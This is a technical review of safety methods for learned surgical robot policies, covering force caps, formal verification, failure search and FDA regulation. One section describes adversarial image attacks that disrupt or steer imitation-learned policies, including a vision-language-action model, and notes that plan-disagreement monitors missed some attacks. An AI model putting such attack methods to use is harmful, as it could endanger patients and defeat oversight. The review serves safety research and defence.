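The success rate stayed above 85% when the module's weight relative to the policy was at most 0.5, but fell to 40% as the weight rose further, because the module follows local rules and has no plan for reaching the target. The researchers chose a weight of 0.1. If this weight blends the two commands, most of each movement comes from the policy, and the blended command may break a constraint that the module's command alone would satisfy.

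It is also unclear how much of the safety came from the module. One passage of the paper describes a training reward that penalizes approaching the vessel wall, but another describes leaving wall constraints out of the reward so that the module could handle them. If the policy was trained with the penalty, it may have learned to avoid the wall without the module's help. Testing the policy in a phantom without the module would show how many violations the module prevented.

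The module has no force limit, and its distance limit is a poor substitute because a wire resting on a stiff vessel wall is almost the same distance from the centreline as one pressing hard on it. In the model, the tip's speed is a smoothed version of the speed at which the robot pushes the other end of the wire, so the predicted tip speed can never exceed the pushing speed. The model therefore could not predict jumps like those in the King's College simulations, where the tip reached about twice the pushing speed.

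### Force caps that need no model of tissue

The simplest protection that works without predicting anything about tissue is a cap on motor torque. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so the electronics that power it can limit the torque whatever the policy commands. If a joint with maximum torque T pushes at a distance L from its axis, the steady force there is at most T/L, apart from the weight of the arm.

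A slipping clutch does the same mechanically. Wang, Housden and colleagues (2019) put one in the joint that tilts an ultrasound probe towards the patient's abdomen, described in *Analysis of a Customized Clutch Joint*. Springs press eight balls into holes in a gear, and the balls carry the motor's torque to the next part of the arm. When resistance at the probe raises the torque to 3.93 newton-metres, the balls slide out of their holes and the joint stops transmitting torque. The springs and the shape of the holes set this limit, so the clutch still works if the sensors, electronics or software fail.

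In 30 bench tests, the clutch slipped at an average of 21.98 newtons, with a standard deviation of 0.96. Adjusting the springs varied the limit from 17 to 24 newtons. The arm's posture affects the distance L and the effect of the arm's weight, so the calculated limit also varied with posture, with a standard deviation of 1.76 newtons.

A cap of 22 newtons is more than twice the limit that Duan and colleagues set for their ultrasound policy, but a much lower cap could prevent a useful scan. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which the force during abdominal scans averaged 8.2 newtons and reached 36.5. The force needed also appears to depend on the patient's body mass index, and a clutch cannot adapt to this during a scan. *A Novel Ultrasound Robot with Force/torque Measurement and Control*, a later paper from the same group, lists the lack of force measurement and online adjustment among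 the limitations of the group's earlier designs.

Even when the clutch slips, the part of the arm beyond it still rests on the patient with a weight of up to 15 newtons, which the team considers safe. If the motor keeps running, the balls drop into the next holes and the probe pushes again, up to the same limit. A clutch in one joint also does not limit a push from another joint.

Moving parts carry energy that a torque cap does not limit. When a mass m moving at speed v hits a spring of stiffness k, the force peaks at v√(km), even if the motor has already stopped. A 2-kilogram mass, about the weight of this robot's wrist, moving at 50 millimetres per second would produce a peak force of 1 newton on Duan and colleagues' back phantom and about 7 newtons on a surface 50 times as stiff.

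Any cap on force at the motor must be high enough to overcome friction. In an invented example, an instrument needs 2 newtons to slide through its port and 1 newton at the tip to do its work, so the cap must be at least 3 newtons. If friction falls to 0.5 newtons, the same cap lets the tip push with 2.5 newtons.

An independent monitor, a separate circuit or computer that does not use the policy's software, can apply a limit closer to the patient. It reads a sensor and stops the robot when the reading passes a threshold. *A Review and Perspective of Techniques for Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound Acquisitions* describes a probe holder by Bao and colleagues that is controlled separately from the robot arm and keeps the force constant, measures it and issues warnings.

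The sensor's location determines what the monitor can detect. As *Medical Robotics for Ultrasound Imaging* explains, a sensor at the tool cannot detect a collision between the patient and another part of the arm. Torque sensors in every joint can detect one, but only with a model of the arm's motion. The monitor also needs its own sensor to be independent of the safety filter, because an offset in a shared sensor's reading causes errors in both.

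Caps and monitors respond to how hard the robot pushes, not where it is. A sharp blade can cut an artery with little force, and a guidewire can enter the wrong branch without pressing on anything. A position filter with a correct map could prevent both, while a torque cap could stop some hard pushes that a position filter allows. A robot that manipulates tissue would need both, but neither prevents a force below the cap from tearing tissue that the instrument is supposed to hold.

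## Formal verification and worst-case search in colonoscopy and tissue retraction

Filters and force caps restrain a policy while it runs. Developers can also examine the policy beforehand, using two methods that can reveal more than a count of failures in ordinary test runs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a policy has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Falsification searches automatically for conditions under which a system breaks a stated requirement. Researchers have applied formal verification to learned surgical policies in two studies, both in simulation and led from the University of Verona.

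### Pushing bounds through a network

A neural network is a chain of simple operations, so a program can calculate how far the output can move when the input stays within a range. Take a policy with a single neuron that turns a scaled force reading x into a speed v, moving more slowly as the contact gets harder:

v = 2·max(0, 1 − x).

Suppose x lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Then 1 − x lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the maximum leaves those values unchanged, and doubling them puts v between 1.2 and 1.6. This calculation covers every input in the range, which no number of test runs could do.

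If the required property is "v at most 1.5", the upper bound of 1.6 is too high to prove it, so the program splits the range. For x from 0.3 to 0.4, v is at most 1.4 and the property holds. For x from 0.2 to 0.3, v can still reach 1.6, so the program splits again. The property holds from 0.25 to 0.3 and fails at every x below 0.25, so the failure is confined to one quarter of the original range.

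The bounds are exact here because x passes through only one neuron. In a larger network, an input reaches the output by many routes, which plain interval arithmetic treats as unrelated. If two neurons both pass on x and the output subtracts one from the other, the true answer is always 0, but the intervals give −0.2 to 0.2. Newer tools remove much of this error by carrying linear formulas in x through the network instead of bare numbers. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports benchmarks in which such tools scaled better than exact solvers as the number of properties grew. All of these tools may still have to split the range into pieces, and in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

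### Lifting fat from a kidney

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) simulates a step in kidney tumour removal in which a robot grasps the fat covering the tumour and lifts it away. The policy receives eight numbers: whether the gripper is closed, the positions of the gripper and its target, and the distance between them. It returns steps of 0.5 millimetres along each axis. The paper does not give the number of neurons in the policy's hidden layers, which largely determines how hard the policy is to verify formally.

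The team drew a safe workspace around the gripper's route and trained two policies, one with a penalty for leaving the workspace or touching an organ and one without. They checked 11 properties, each covering one side of the workspace in one phase of the task. Each property requires the network to score the unsafe action below another action for every input in a given range. The program split the input range until it could classify each piece as safe or unsafe, then added up the unsafe pieces. Pore and colleagues call the unsafe share of the range the violation rate. In the one-neuron example it would be 25%.

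| Property | Violation rate without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Approach, side facing the spine | 91.4% | 24.4% |
| Approach, lower z limit | 61.5% | 9.4% |
| Approach, upper z limit | 29.8% | 0% |
| Retraction, lower y limit | 75.0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 properties | 27.0% | 3.1% |

The penalty barely affected the task, since both policies exposed about the same share of the tumour. But the average of 3.1% is a poor measure of the risk, because nearly three quarters of the remaining violations involve the side facing the spine, where a collision would be among the most serious.

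Penalising only some of the violations led to others. A policy trained on three of the approach properties had no violations of those three, but it violated the upper z limit, which was not one of them, across 100% of the input range. A policy stopped halfway through training with all the penalties had an average violation rate of 39%, higher than that of the policy trained without penalties.

Pore and colleagues call the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of a violation, but it is one only if the policy encounters every input in the range about equally often. A policy that spent half its time in the unsafe 3% would violate the properties half the time. The researchers recorded which inputs arose in 1,000 simulated runs, and dangerous ones were rare. This is better evidence about probability than the violation rate, but it holds only for the simulator. The proof also compares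 only the actions' scores. The researchers say the policy chooses the highest-scoring action "with some stochasticity", so it may sometimes choose a lower-scoring action, which the proof does not cover.

### Selecting a colonoscopy policy by proof

In colonoscopy a doctor pushes a flexible endoscope through the large bowel, and the main mechanical danger is perforating the bowel wall. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) models the endoscope's tip as a 36-millimetre capsule with a camera, moving through a simulated soft colon at a constant 3 millimetres per second. The policy steers up, down, left, right or not at all.

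Proofs about full camera images require a lot of computation, so the team reduced each image to a 4 × 4 grid of average brightness. The network has 16 inputs and five outputs, and again the paper does not state the size of the hidden layers. A bright area suggests a nearby wall, because the wall reflects the endoscope's light. Each of the four properties covers one edge of the image. If the squares along that edge have a brightness between 0.8 and 1 and the others between 0 and 0.6, the policy must not steer towards that edge.

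The team compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a constrained version. The constrained version also counts a cost of one point for every step in which the capsule touches the wall, and it maximises

J_r − λ(J_C − d),

where J_r is the expected reward, J_C the expected total cost and d the permitted cost, here 500. Training raises the weight λ while the cost is above d and lowers it otherwise, whereas the retraction study used a fixed penalty. The limit still applies to an average, and 500 contact steps are a long way from none. Corsi and colleagues therefore use the constraint only to make good policies more common, and rely on verification to find them.

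The researchers trained 5,000 policies on the hardest of four colon models, each from different random starting values. For each method, they kept the 300 policies with the highest success rates and fewest collisions, and ran a verification program on all of them.

| Property | Ordinary policies that violate it | Constrained policies that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not steer up towards a bright wall | 300 of 300 | 221 of 300 |
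| Do not steer down | 246 | 198 |
| Do not steer left | 80 | 53 |
| Do not steer right | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that satisfy all four | 0 | 3 |

Both methods reached the end of the colon model in every run, so the success rate did not reflect these violations. The team suspects that the capsule rarely encountered a bright upper wall during training.

If the four violations were independent, about ten of the constrained policies would have satisfied all four properties, but only three did. This suggests that policies which avoid one wall tend to steer into another, much as the partly penalised retraction policies did. The table also counts a policy as a violator if a single input breaks the property, so it does not show whether constrained training made the unsafe regions smaller. A violation rate like Pore and colleagues' would have shown that.

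When the policy with the best test score is selected from many, its score is partly luck, as in the thrombectomy work. Selecting by proof avoids this problem. A proof gives the same answer every time, so checking 300 policies does not weaken the result for the three that passed. Current practice relies more on scores. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), for example, uses a learned video simulator to find the surgical policy with the highest success rate before anyone tries it on the robot. Success rate would not have distinguished the three verified colonoscopy policies from the rest.

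But the four properties leave large gaps. None of them applies if a square has a brightness of 0.7, if two edges are bright at once, or if the capsule faces the wall and the whole image is bright. In that last case no choice would be safe, because the capsule keeps advancing and the policy has no command to stop or retreat. Brightness is also only a stand-in for distance, and it changes with the lighting and with fluid on the wall. Corsi and colleagues leave both effects to future work, along with tests on a real robot.

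The verification program found an input that made one ordinary policy steer towards the wall, even though it differed from a safe input by just 0.18 in a single square. An attacker would look for such inputs, but they can also occur without an attack. When the team mapped an ordinary policy's violations in a colon model, most were at sharp bends, which every colonoscopy has to pass.

### What a proof about one decision leaves out

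Both studies verified the network's output at a single moment. The proofs do not cover how the tissue responds, what the policy does next, or inputs outside the stated ranges.

Suppose a developer proves that a retraction policy never moves more than 0.5 millimetres in one step. On tissue with a stiffness of 0.2 newtons per millimetre, each 0.5-millimetre step in the same direction adds 0.1 newtons. After 11 steps the force exceeds a limit of 1.0 newton, even though every step satisfied the proven property. The developer would have to prove that the force stays within the limit over the whole sequence of steps, which requires a model of the tissue.

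Closed-loop verification alternates between the network and the physical system. It calculates the range of possible actions from the range of possible states, then the range of next states from those actions, and repeats. Small errors in the bounds accumulate, so the ranges widen with each step. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's comparison of four leading tools on 12 benchmark problems. In one of these, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed, and the tools have to prove that it keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down. The car's motion follows a few known equations, but nobody has equations of that quality for fat being pulled off a kidney.

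*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) addresses this missing model for robots that touch things. The method adds enough uncertainty to the model that its range of possible outputs encloses every measurement from the real robot, so that a safety proof for the model can carry over to the robot. Tang and Althoff tested it on two industrial-style arms with three joints each. Like the safety filter of Hu and colleagues, the method relies on past measurements to bound the model's error, and a new patient's tissue may behave in ways those measurements did not cover.

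Network size is another obstacle to verification. In a February 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, Marzari checked whether two image-recognition networks kept their answers when a black square covered part of the picture. Checking 100 images took a reported 94 seconds for a network with 112,000 parameters and 1,086 seconds for one with 123,000. The image network in the rabbit experiment has about 700 times as many parameters as the larger of these. Policies with memory, such as the newer thrombectomy policies, are even harder to verify because their output depends on everything they have seen so far. Marzari and colleagues write that most tools handle memory only over a fixed number of steps.

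These obstacles probably explain why no study since 2023 appears to have formally verified a surgical policy's network. The medical example in Marzari's thesis is still the colonoscopy study. Surgical robotics researchers have turned instead to safety filters, which need no proof about the network.

Researchers outside medicine have further developed the idea behind the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues compare methods that map all the unsafe inputs of a network. For a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method took 0.3 seconds and mapped about 90% of the unsafe region, with an error of 0.06%. The sampled map is enough to show a developer where to train more, but not to declare the remaining inputs safe. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets the policy act alone in regions where verification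 has proved it safe and uses a filter only elsewhere, which saves computing time.

### Searching for failures

Falsification needs no access to the network's parameters. It runs the policy, the robot and the simulated patient together, so it works for policies far too large to verify and tests the whole procedure instead of one decision. It can show that a failure exists, but it cannot prove that there are none.

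The developer first has to define failure precisely enough for a computer to check. *ViSpec* (2015), a tool for writing such requirements, includes a surgical example in which the force f must not exceed f_max at any time during a 30-second operation when the robot is not puncturing tissue. The search program then needs a measure of how close each run came to failing. A natural one is the margin, the smallest value of f_max − f during the run.

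For a thrombectomy policy with a limit of 1.5 newtons, an optimiser might vary the vessel's shape, the friction of its wall, the stiffness of the wire, the control delay and the error in tracking the tip. If the force peaks at 0.9 newtons in the first run, the margin is 0.6 newtons. If more friction lowers the margin to 0.4, the optimiser increases friction again, perhaps with a longer delay, and continues until the margin falls below zero or the budget runs out.

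An optimiser that only wants a negative margin will often find an absurd case, such as an artery with ten times the normal friction. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E,

where the s are the states of the simulation, the a are the disturbances that the search chooses, P is the probability of the whole sequence, and E is the set of failures. The search is itself usually a reinforcement learning policy, rewarded for causing failures by probable means.

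Likelihood can change which failure a developer should fix first. Suppose friction and delay vary independently and follow normal distributions. One failure needs friction three standard deviations above average, while another needs friction and delay each 1.5 standard deviations above average. Neither condition in the second case is unusual alone, and the combination has about nine times the probability density of the first case. Tests that vary one condition at a time would miss the second failure.

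The ranking depends on the distributions that the developer supplies, and for friction in living brain arteries these would be largely guesses. Errors in the simulator also affect the search. A search in the King's College simulator could have missed the policies' consistent failure to reach the left carotid in the phantom, or reported failures that occur only in simulation.

More detailed simulators reduce this problem but run slowly, and a search needs many runs. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first find failures in a crude, fast simulator and then adapt them to the detailed one. In their case studies, this took significantly fewer steps of detailed simulation than searching only in the detailed simulator. A thrombectomy developer could similarly find failures in a simulator with rigid vessel walls,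 then adapt them to one with elastic walls.

### Directed search and random sampling on an eye-surgery robot

No published study appears to apply falsification or adaptive stress testing to a learned surgical policy. The closest work, *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests a simulated eye-surgery robot whose controller is not described as learned. The robot withdrew a needle from an eye through an entry channel with a radius of 0.5 millimetres, and a run failed if the needle tip entered the eye's wall anywhere else. The test varied only the needle's starting angle and depth, and it did not measure force.

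The team compared choosing starting positions at random with choosing them by a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions that led to failures, then alters and recombines them. Each method had four sets of 4,603 runs, the number of failure-free random runs needed to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

| | Random sampling | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 3.4% | 89.5% |
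| Share of the grid of starting positions visited | 52% | 12% |
| Types of failure found | 6 | 7 |
| Failure rate with a known defect put back | 3.3% | 91.3% |

The algorithm deliberately returns to dangerous positions, so the 89.5% is not the robot's overall failure rate. It also started from areas that earlier tests had marked as risky, so part of its advantage came from prior knowledge. The 3.4% is a real failure rate, but only under the team's method of sampling starting positions, which may not match those in surgery.

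Random sampling was enough to show that this controller was unsafe, but it could not distinguish the repaired software from an older version with a defect that acts only when two motors are near their limits. The two versions failed at practically the same rate in random sampling because only about 4% of the runs came near those limits. The genetic search made about 14 times as many runs near the limits, and its overall failure rate was 1.8 percentage points higher for the defective version.

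Jiang and colleagues also divided the possible starting positions into 5,075 cells and tested one position in each. These tests found only three of the seven types of failure, because different positions within a cell can fail in different ways. *Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems for Surgical Applications* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a similar grid to test a robot arm that inserts needles into a lung. The tests exposed several software flaws but could not expose failures caused by moving tissue, because the simulated lung did not breathe or deform.

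The nearest example for a learned policy comes from general robotics. *ROBOGATE* (2026) tests robot policies before deployment by concentrating simulated runs near the boundary between success and failure. It then fits a statistical model of the risk, which developers can use to set operating limits. In surgery, such a limit might exclude patients whose arteries bend more sharply than a tested angle.

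A directed search that finds no failures does not support a claim such as "the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000", because its runs are not random draws from the intended patients. Importance sampling can estimate the failure rate from directed runs by weighting each one. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, give the weight as p/q, where p is the probability of the conditions in reality and q is their probability in the search. Suppose a dangerous bend occurs in 1 patient in 10,000 and always causes a failure. A search that includes the bend in 1 run in 10 gives each such failure a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimated failure rate is 1 in 10,000, obtained with far fewer runs than random sampling would need. The method works only if the developer knows p and the search can reach every kind of failure.

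## Adversarial attacks on camera-guided surgical policies

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a policy's input, chosen to make the policy act wrongly. In the colonoscopy study, one policy steered towards the bowel wall after a small change to one square of a 16-square image. A full camera image has thousands of times as many values, and an attacker could alter all of them slightly. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* showed in 2017 that such changes significantly degrade reinforcement learning policies. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) attacked general-purpose robot policies that follow images and written instructions.

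Jin, Chen and colleagues describe their June 2026 paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks*, as the first study of such attacks on learned surgical policies.

### The policies and the attacker

The team trained three kinds of policy by imitation learning on the da Vinci Research Kit. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) and a diffusion policy learned only from the team's demonstrations, while π0, a large vision-language-action model, had already been trained on data from many robots. Each policy received the robot's joint readings and an image from a camera mounted beside the workspace, not from an endoscope.

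The two tasks were debridement, in which the gripper picked a piece of foam off a soft phantom and dropped it into a container, and suturing, in which it pushed a needle into a phantom wound. All 620 physical trials used phantoms, not animal tissue.

A disruptive attack is meant to push the policy's action as far as possible from what it would have been, while a steering attack is meant to push it in a direction the attacker chooses, such as bending the wrist joint one way. The image changes took three forms: a fixed pattern prepared in advance, a new pattern computed for every image, and a change that resembles a shift in lighting.

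The attacker is assumed to know the policy's parameters and training data. For the second and third methods, the attacker is also assumed to see the current image. The attacker can alter the image before it reaches the policy, but cannot change the joint readings, the controller or the motor commands.

### Task success and departures from the path

Each figure below for the disruptive attacks comes from ten trials.

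| Image given to the policy | Debridement success, ACT / diffusion / π0 | Suturing success, ACT / diffusion / π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90% / 90% / 70% | 60% / 70% / 50% |
| Random noise | 90% / 80% / 60% | 50% / 70% / 50% |
| Fixed pattern | 60% / 50% / 0% | 10% / 30% / 20% |
| New pattern for each image | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Lighting-like change | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

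Across both attack modes, average success fell from 72% to 11%. ACT and π0 tended to overshoot early and abruptly. The diffusion policy moved more smoothly, but its errors built up until it missed the foam or held the needle at an angle that could snap it.

The steering attacks ruined the task almost as often, but they moved the target joint only slightly in the chosen direction. The lighting-like change moved it by 1.9% to 4.6% of its normal action per step in debridement, and by less than 1% in suturing, where the phantom resisted. The other two methods moved it by about zero, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Small shifts can add up over many steps, but these results are much stronger evidence that an attacker can spoil a task than that an attacker can aim the instrument at a chosen artery.

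The team tested whether a supervisor would notice an attack in time by showing nine students from their laboratory recordings of attacked debridement runs. The students pressed a key when something looked wrong.

| Disruptive attack | Average time to notice | Average departure from the unattacked path |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 6.3 s | 11.7 mm |
| New pattern for each image | 1.8 s | 12.1 mm |
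| Lighting-like change | 5.2 s | 43.4 mm |

The students noticed the second attack soonest because computing each pattern visibly slowed the video. With the other two attacks, they tended to react once the gripper had drifted off the board or missed a grasp. The team calls this experiment informal, and with 27 trials and no surgeons it gives only a rough idea of reaction times. A surgeon might spot a bad movement sooner, but the students had been told to expect one.

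Jin and colleagues did not report speeds or measure force. If the instrument drifted steadily from its path until the keypress, it did so at an average of about 2 to 8 millimetres per second, although the abrupt overshoots must have been faster.

### Why a small image change can cause a large movement

Suppose that a policy's output were a simple weighted sum of the numbers in the image, v = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Changing every xᵢ by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that raises v, changes the output by

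Δv = ε Σ |wᵢ|.

If all n weights have the same size w, this equals εwn. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the total is typically only εw√n. The policies in the study received colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, so a chosen change would move the output about 390 times as far as random noise of the same size. A neural network often behaves much like a weighted sum when the changes to its input are small. This would explain why random noise hardly affected the surgical policies, while a chosen pattern of similar visibility made them fail.

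The general limit on this effect is the policy's Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which

‖π(x + δ) − π(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

holds for every input x and change δ. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) trains policies with a bound on L, which guarantees a limit on how much performance an attacker can take away. The bound is cautious, since a policy with a large L may still be robust in practice.

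A wrong movement can also put the robot in a situation that the training demonstrations did not cover, where its next action may be poor even if the camera image is unaltered.

### Policies that output sequences of actions

All three surgical policies, like the policy in the rabbit experiment, output a sequence of movements, and the robot does not respond to new images until the policy makes its next plan. Yee and colleagues ran the rabbit policy at five steps per second, so one corrupted image could determine a whole three-step plan lasting 0.6 seconds. At its speed limit, the robot could move 30 millimetres in that time. A policy that chooses one step at a time could start correcting after 0.2 seconds.

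Evidence from general robotics supports this concern. In *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026), policies that carried out eight actions per plan did significantly worse when the goal moved than versions that carried out one. But replanning does not reliably correct errors. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small errors into robots' actions and found that they did not consistently shrink, whether the robot continued its plan or made a new one.

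In the rabbit project's simulator, replanning after every action raised the share of runs with a port violation from 19% to 69%. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) suggest a likely reason in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. Carrying out longer sequences of actions before replanning helps policies with a short memory imitate people, whose next move depends on what they did before. The rabbit policy saw only the last 0.2 seconds. When Zeng and colleagues gave policies a long enough memory, the ones that replanned most often performed best.

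The only direct comparison of single-step and sequence-predicting policies under attack used simulated, non-surgical tasks. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested fixed patterns against five kinds of imitation-learned policy. In the easiest task, lifting a cube, success fell from 97% to 7% for a basic single-step policy and from 100% to 47% for a diffusion policy, which predicts a sequence of actions. In two harder tasks, no policy succeeded more than 5% of the time. Predicting a sequence may have helped in the easiest task, but the two policies also compute actions differently, so the sequence may not explain the gap.

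Planning actions in sequences allows one defence that single-step planning lacks. If the robot replans before a sequence ends, several plans cover the same moment, and many systems average them. Suppose six plans specify a movement of 1 millimetre and a seventh, corrupted plan specifies 36. The average is 6 millimetres, but the median is still 1. Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, replaced the average with the median in simulated tasks outside surgery. With bursts of corrupted images, this raised the success rate at moving a can from 33.5% to 67.5%.

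The median is guaranteed to stay within the range of the clean plans only if fewer than half of the plans are corrupted. A visible patch fixed in the scene affected all the plans in the same way, and both methods succeeded in 19% of runs with the patch present. The surgical attacks altered every image, so the guarantee would not have applied to them either.

### The defences tested

Jin and colleagues tried two standard defences, JPEG compression and adversarial training, with ACT on the debridement task. JPEG compression removes fine detail from the image, including much of a fine-grained attack. Adversarial training uses attacked images to train the policy.

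| | No defence | Compression | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | Not reported | 30% |
| Fixed pattern | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| New pattern for each image | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| Lighting-like change | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, so both improvements from compression could be due to chance. Compression did not help against the lighting-like change, which alters the whole image and remains when compression removes detail. Adversarial training made the policy's grasping so imprecise that it failed most trials even without an attack.

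A defence can also look better than it is when it is tested against a weak attack. Jiang trained the image-processing part of a simulated policy to resist a published attack, and the training recovered 44% of the success rate lost to that attack. Against a strengthened version of the same attack, it recovered 7%. Monitors that raise an alarm when successive plans disagree can also miss attacks. The patch in the scene cut success to 4%, but one monitor never raised an alarm and another did so in 2% of runs, because the plans were all wrong in the same way.

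### The access an attacker would need

No hospital robot lets a learned policy manipulate tissue, so these attacks don't threaten patients today. To attack a future robot this way, someone would need access to the connection between its camera and its policy. Popular Science's *Robots Used In Long-Distance Surgery Can Easily Be Hacked* describes a precedent in remote surgery, where researchers found that a surgical robot's video connection was publicly accessible. They recommended encrypting the data and monitoring the network. A robot whose camera, policy and motors are wired together in one room is harder for an attacker to reach.

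Needing to know the policy hinders attackers less than it seems, because research groups increasingly publish their parameters and data, and a manufacturer might build on a published model. In the surgical study, an attack resembling a lighting change, prepared with ACT, also disrupted π0 at suturing, though the fixed pattern transferred poorly. Kalra and colleagues attacked a diffusion policy with patterns computed from a separately trained copy. The policy's success rate fell to 0% and 12% in the two harder tasks but stayed at 97% in the easy one.

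Someone who can rewrite the video may not need a sophisticated attack. In Jiang's simulation, blanking two of every seven images cut success from 100% to 51%, about as much as an optimised attack on the same share of images. An intruder who reaches the robot's control computer could send commands directly to the motors. Adversarial perturbations are therefore most useful to an attacker who can alter images but not commands, and who wants the failure to look like an accident. Encrypting and authenticating the video, which is part of the cybersecurity regulators ask for, would block all attacks on that link, whereas a more robust policy would withstand only some.

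### Smoke, blood and a shifted camera

Ordinary changes in the camera image during an operation can also reduce success as much as a deliberate attack. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations on a suture pad to train three kinds of policy to pick up a needle with a da Vinci research robot. Average success across the three was 80% on the pad, 18% on ex vivo pig liver and gallbladder, and 10% on chicken breast with fake blood. The drop of 62 percentage points from pad to pig tissue matches the average effect of the deliberate attacks. Real tissue also differs from a pad in shape and softness, but Chen and colleagues saw the policies misjudge the target's position or depth, which suggests that the failures were visual.

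Adding 500 clips from surgical videos made the training images more varied and raised success to 42% on the pig tissue and 20% on the chicken. But doubling the number of demonstrations on the pad lowered success on the pig tissue to 8%.

Other results vary with the disturbance:

- **Blood.** The Independent reported in 2025 that SRT-H, a learned gallbladder-surgery system tested ex vivo, kept working when researchers changed the tissue's appearance with blood-like dyes.
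- **Camera position.** In *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning* (2026), a 3-centimetre shift cut success from 95% to 35% for ACT, and to 65% for a policy trained with varied camera positions. In the simulated tasks of *SuFIA-BC* (2025), several policies tolerated shifts of 1 centimetre.
- **Background.** Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, removed the blue drape around a silicone phantom. Of four policies trained to grasp a suture thread, π0 coped best.
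- **Blur, noise and partial blockage.** In *FlowScope* (2026), 12 such changes moved surgical policies' planned positions only 0.19 to 0.30 millimetres further from the demonstrations. This was a test on recorded images, where errors cannot build up, and its results did not track success on the real robot.

Smoke is the largest gap in testing. Researchers at Intuitive Surgical, the maker of da Vinci, write in *Seeing Through Smoke* (2026) that smoke from electric cutting can severely degrade the endoscope's view. They trained software to remove smoke from the image and examined how this affected depth estimation and instrument recognition, but not a policy's movements. The policy tested in rabbits cut with electricity for 3.0 to 4.6 seconds in each of three animals, but the effect of smoke on it was not tested separately. There also appears to be no published test of a learned surgical policy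 under controlled glare.

For patient safety, these natural disturbances deserve attention first because some of them occur in nearly every operation. But testing with them does not replace testing against attacks. Random noise barely affected the policies that a deliberately chosen pattern defeated, so a policy can pass a test with ordinary disturbances and still have a serious weakness.

### What a limit outside the policy would have stopped

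Missing a piece of foam causes no injury, and the study does not report how many of the failures would have damaged tissue. The size of the departures does indicate how much extra force a failure could apply. On Duan and colleagues' back phantom, pressing 11.7 millimetres too deep would add 2.3 newtons, and pressing 43.4 millimetres too deep would add 8.5 newtons if the stiffness stayed constant.

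A force limit with its own sensor could stop such a push, but it would not stop a needle from entering the wrong spot or make the gripper find the foam.

A speed limit would have slowed the abrupt overshoots, but probably not the gradual drift. The limit in the rabbit experiment, 50 millimetres per second, is several times the average rates of departure. Observers needed 5.2 seconds to notice the lighting-like attack. Keeping an instrument within 5 millimetres of its path for that long would require a limit below 1 millimetre per second, which is too slow for most surgery.

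A filter that calculated the instrument's position from the joint readings could have kept the gripper from leaving the board, because the attacker in this study could not alter those readings. If the filter instead used the same camera as the policy to locate forbidden tissue or estimate force, the attack could have caused errors in both.

Yee and colleagues used several such independent limits in their tests on live rabbits. The robot would stop if the shaft strayed more than 5 millimetres from its port, and electric cutting required, among other conditions, a closed jaw, two consecutive requests from the policy and an operator's permission. A misled policy could still have moved the tip to the wrong organ while the shaft pivoted correctly in the port, closed the jaw there and requested current twice in a row. The operator, who was also watching through an endoscope, would then have been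 the last safeguard.

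## The FDA's 2026 draft guidance on surgical robots and its workshop on autonomy

Research groups decide which forces to measure and how many tests to run, but a company that wants to sell a medical robot in the United States has to satisfy the FDA. In September 2026 the agency published draft guidance on the evidence it wants for surgical robots, but the draft is for robots that a surgeon steers. In December it held a workshop on robots that act autonomously or at a distance from the surgeon.

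### How the FDA authorizes a device

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market. Most moderate-risk (class II) devices go through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and new technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A moderate-risk device without a predicate can take the De Novo route. The FDA then writes special controls, which are requirements for that type of device, and the device can serve as a predicate for later ones. High-risk (class III) devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show safety and effectiveness directly.

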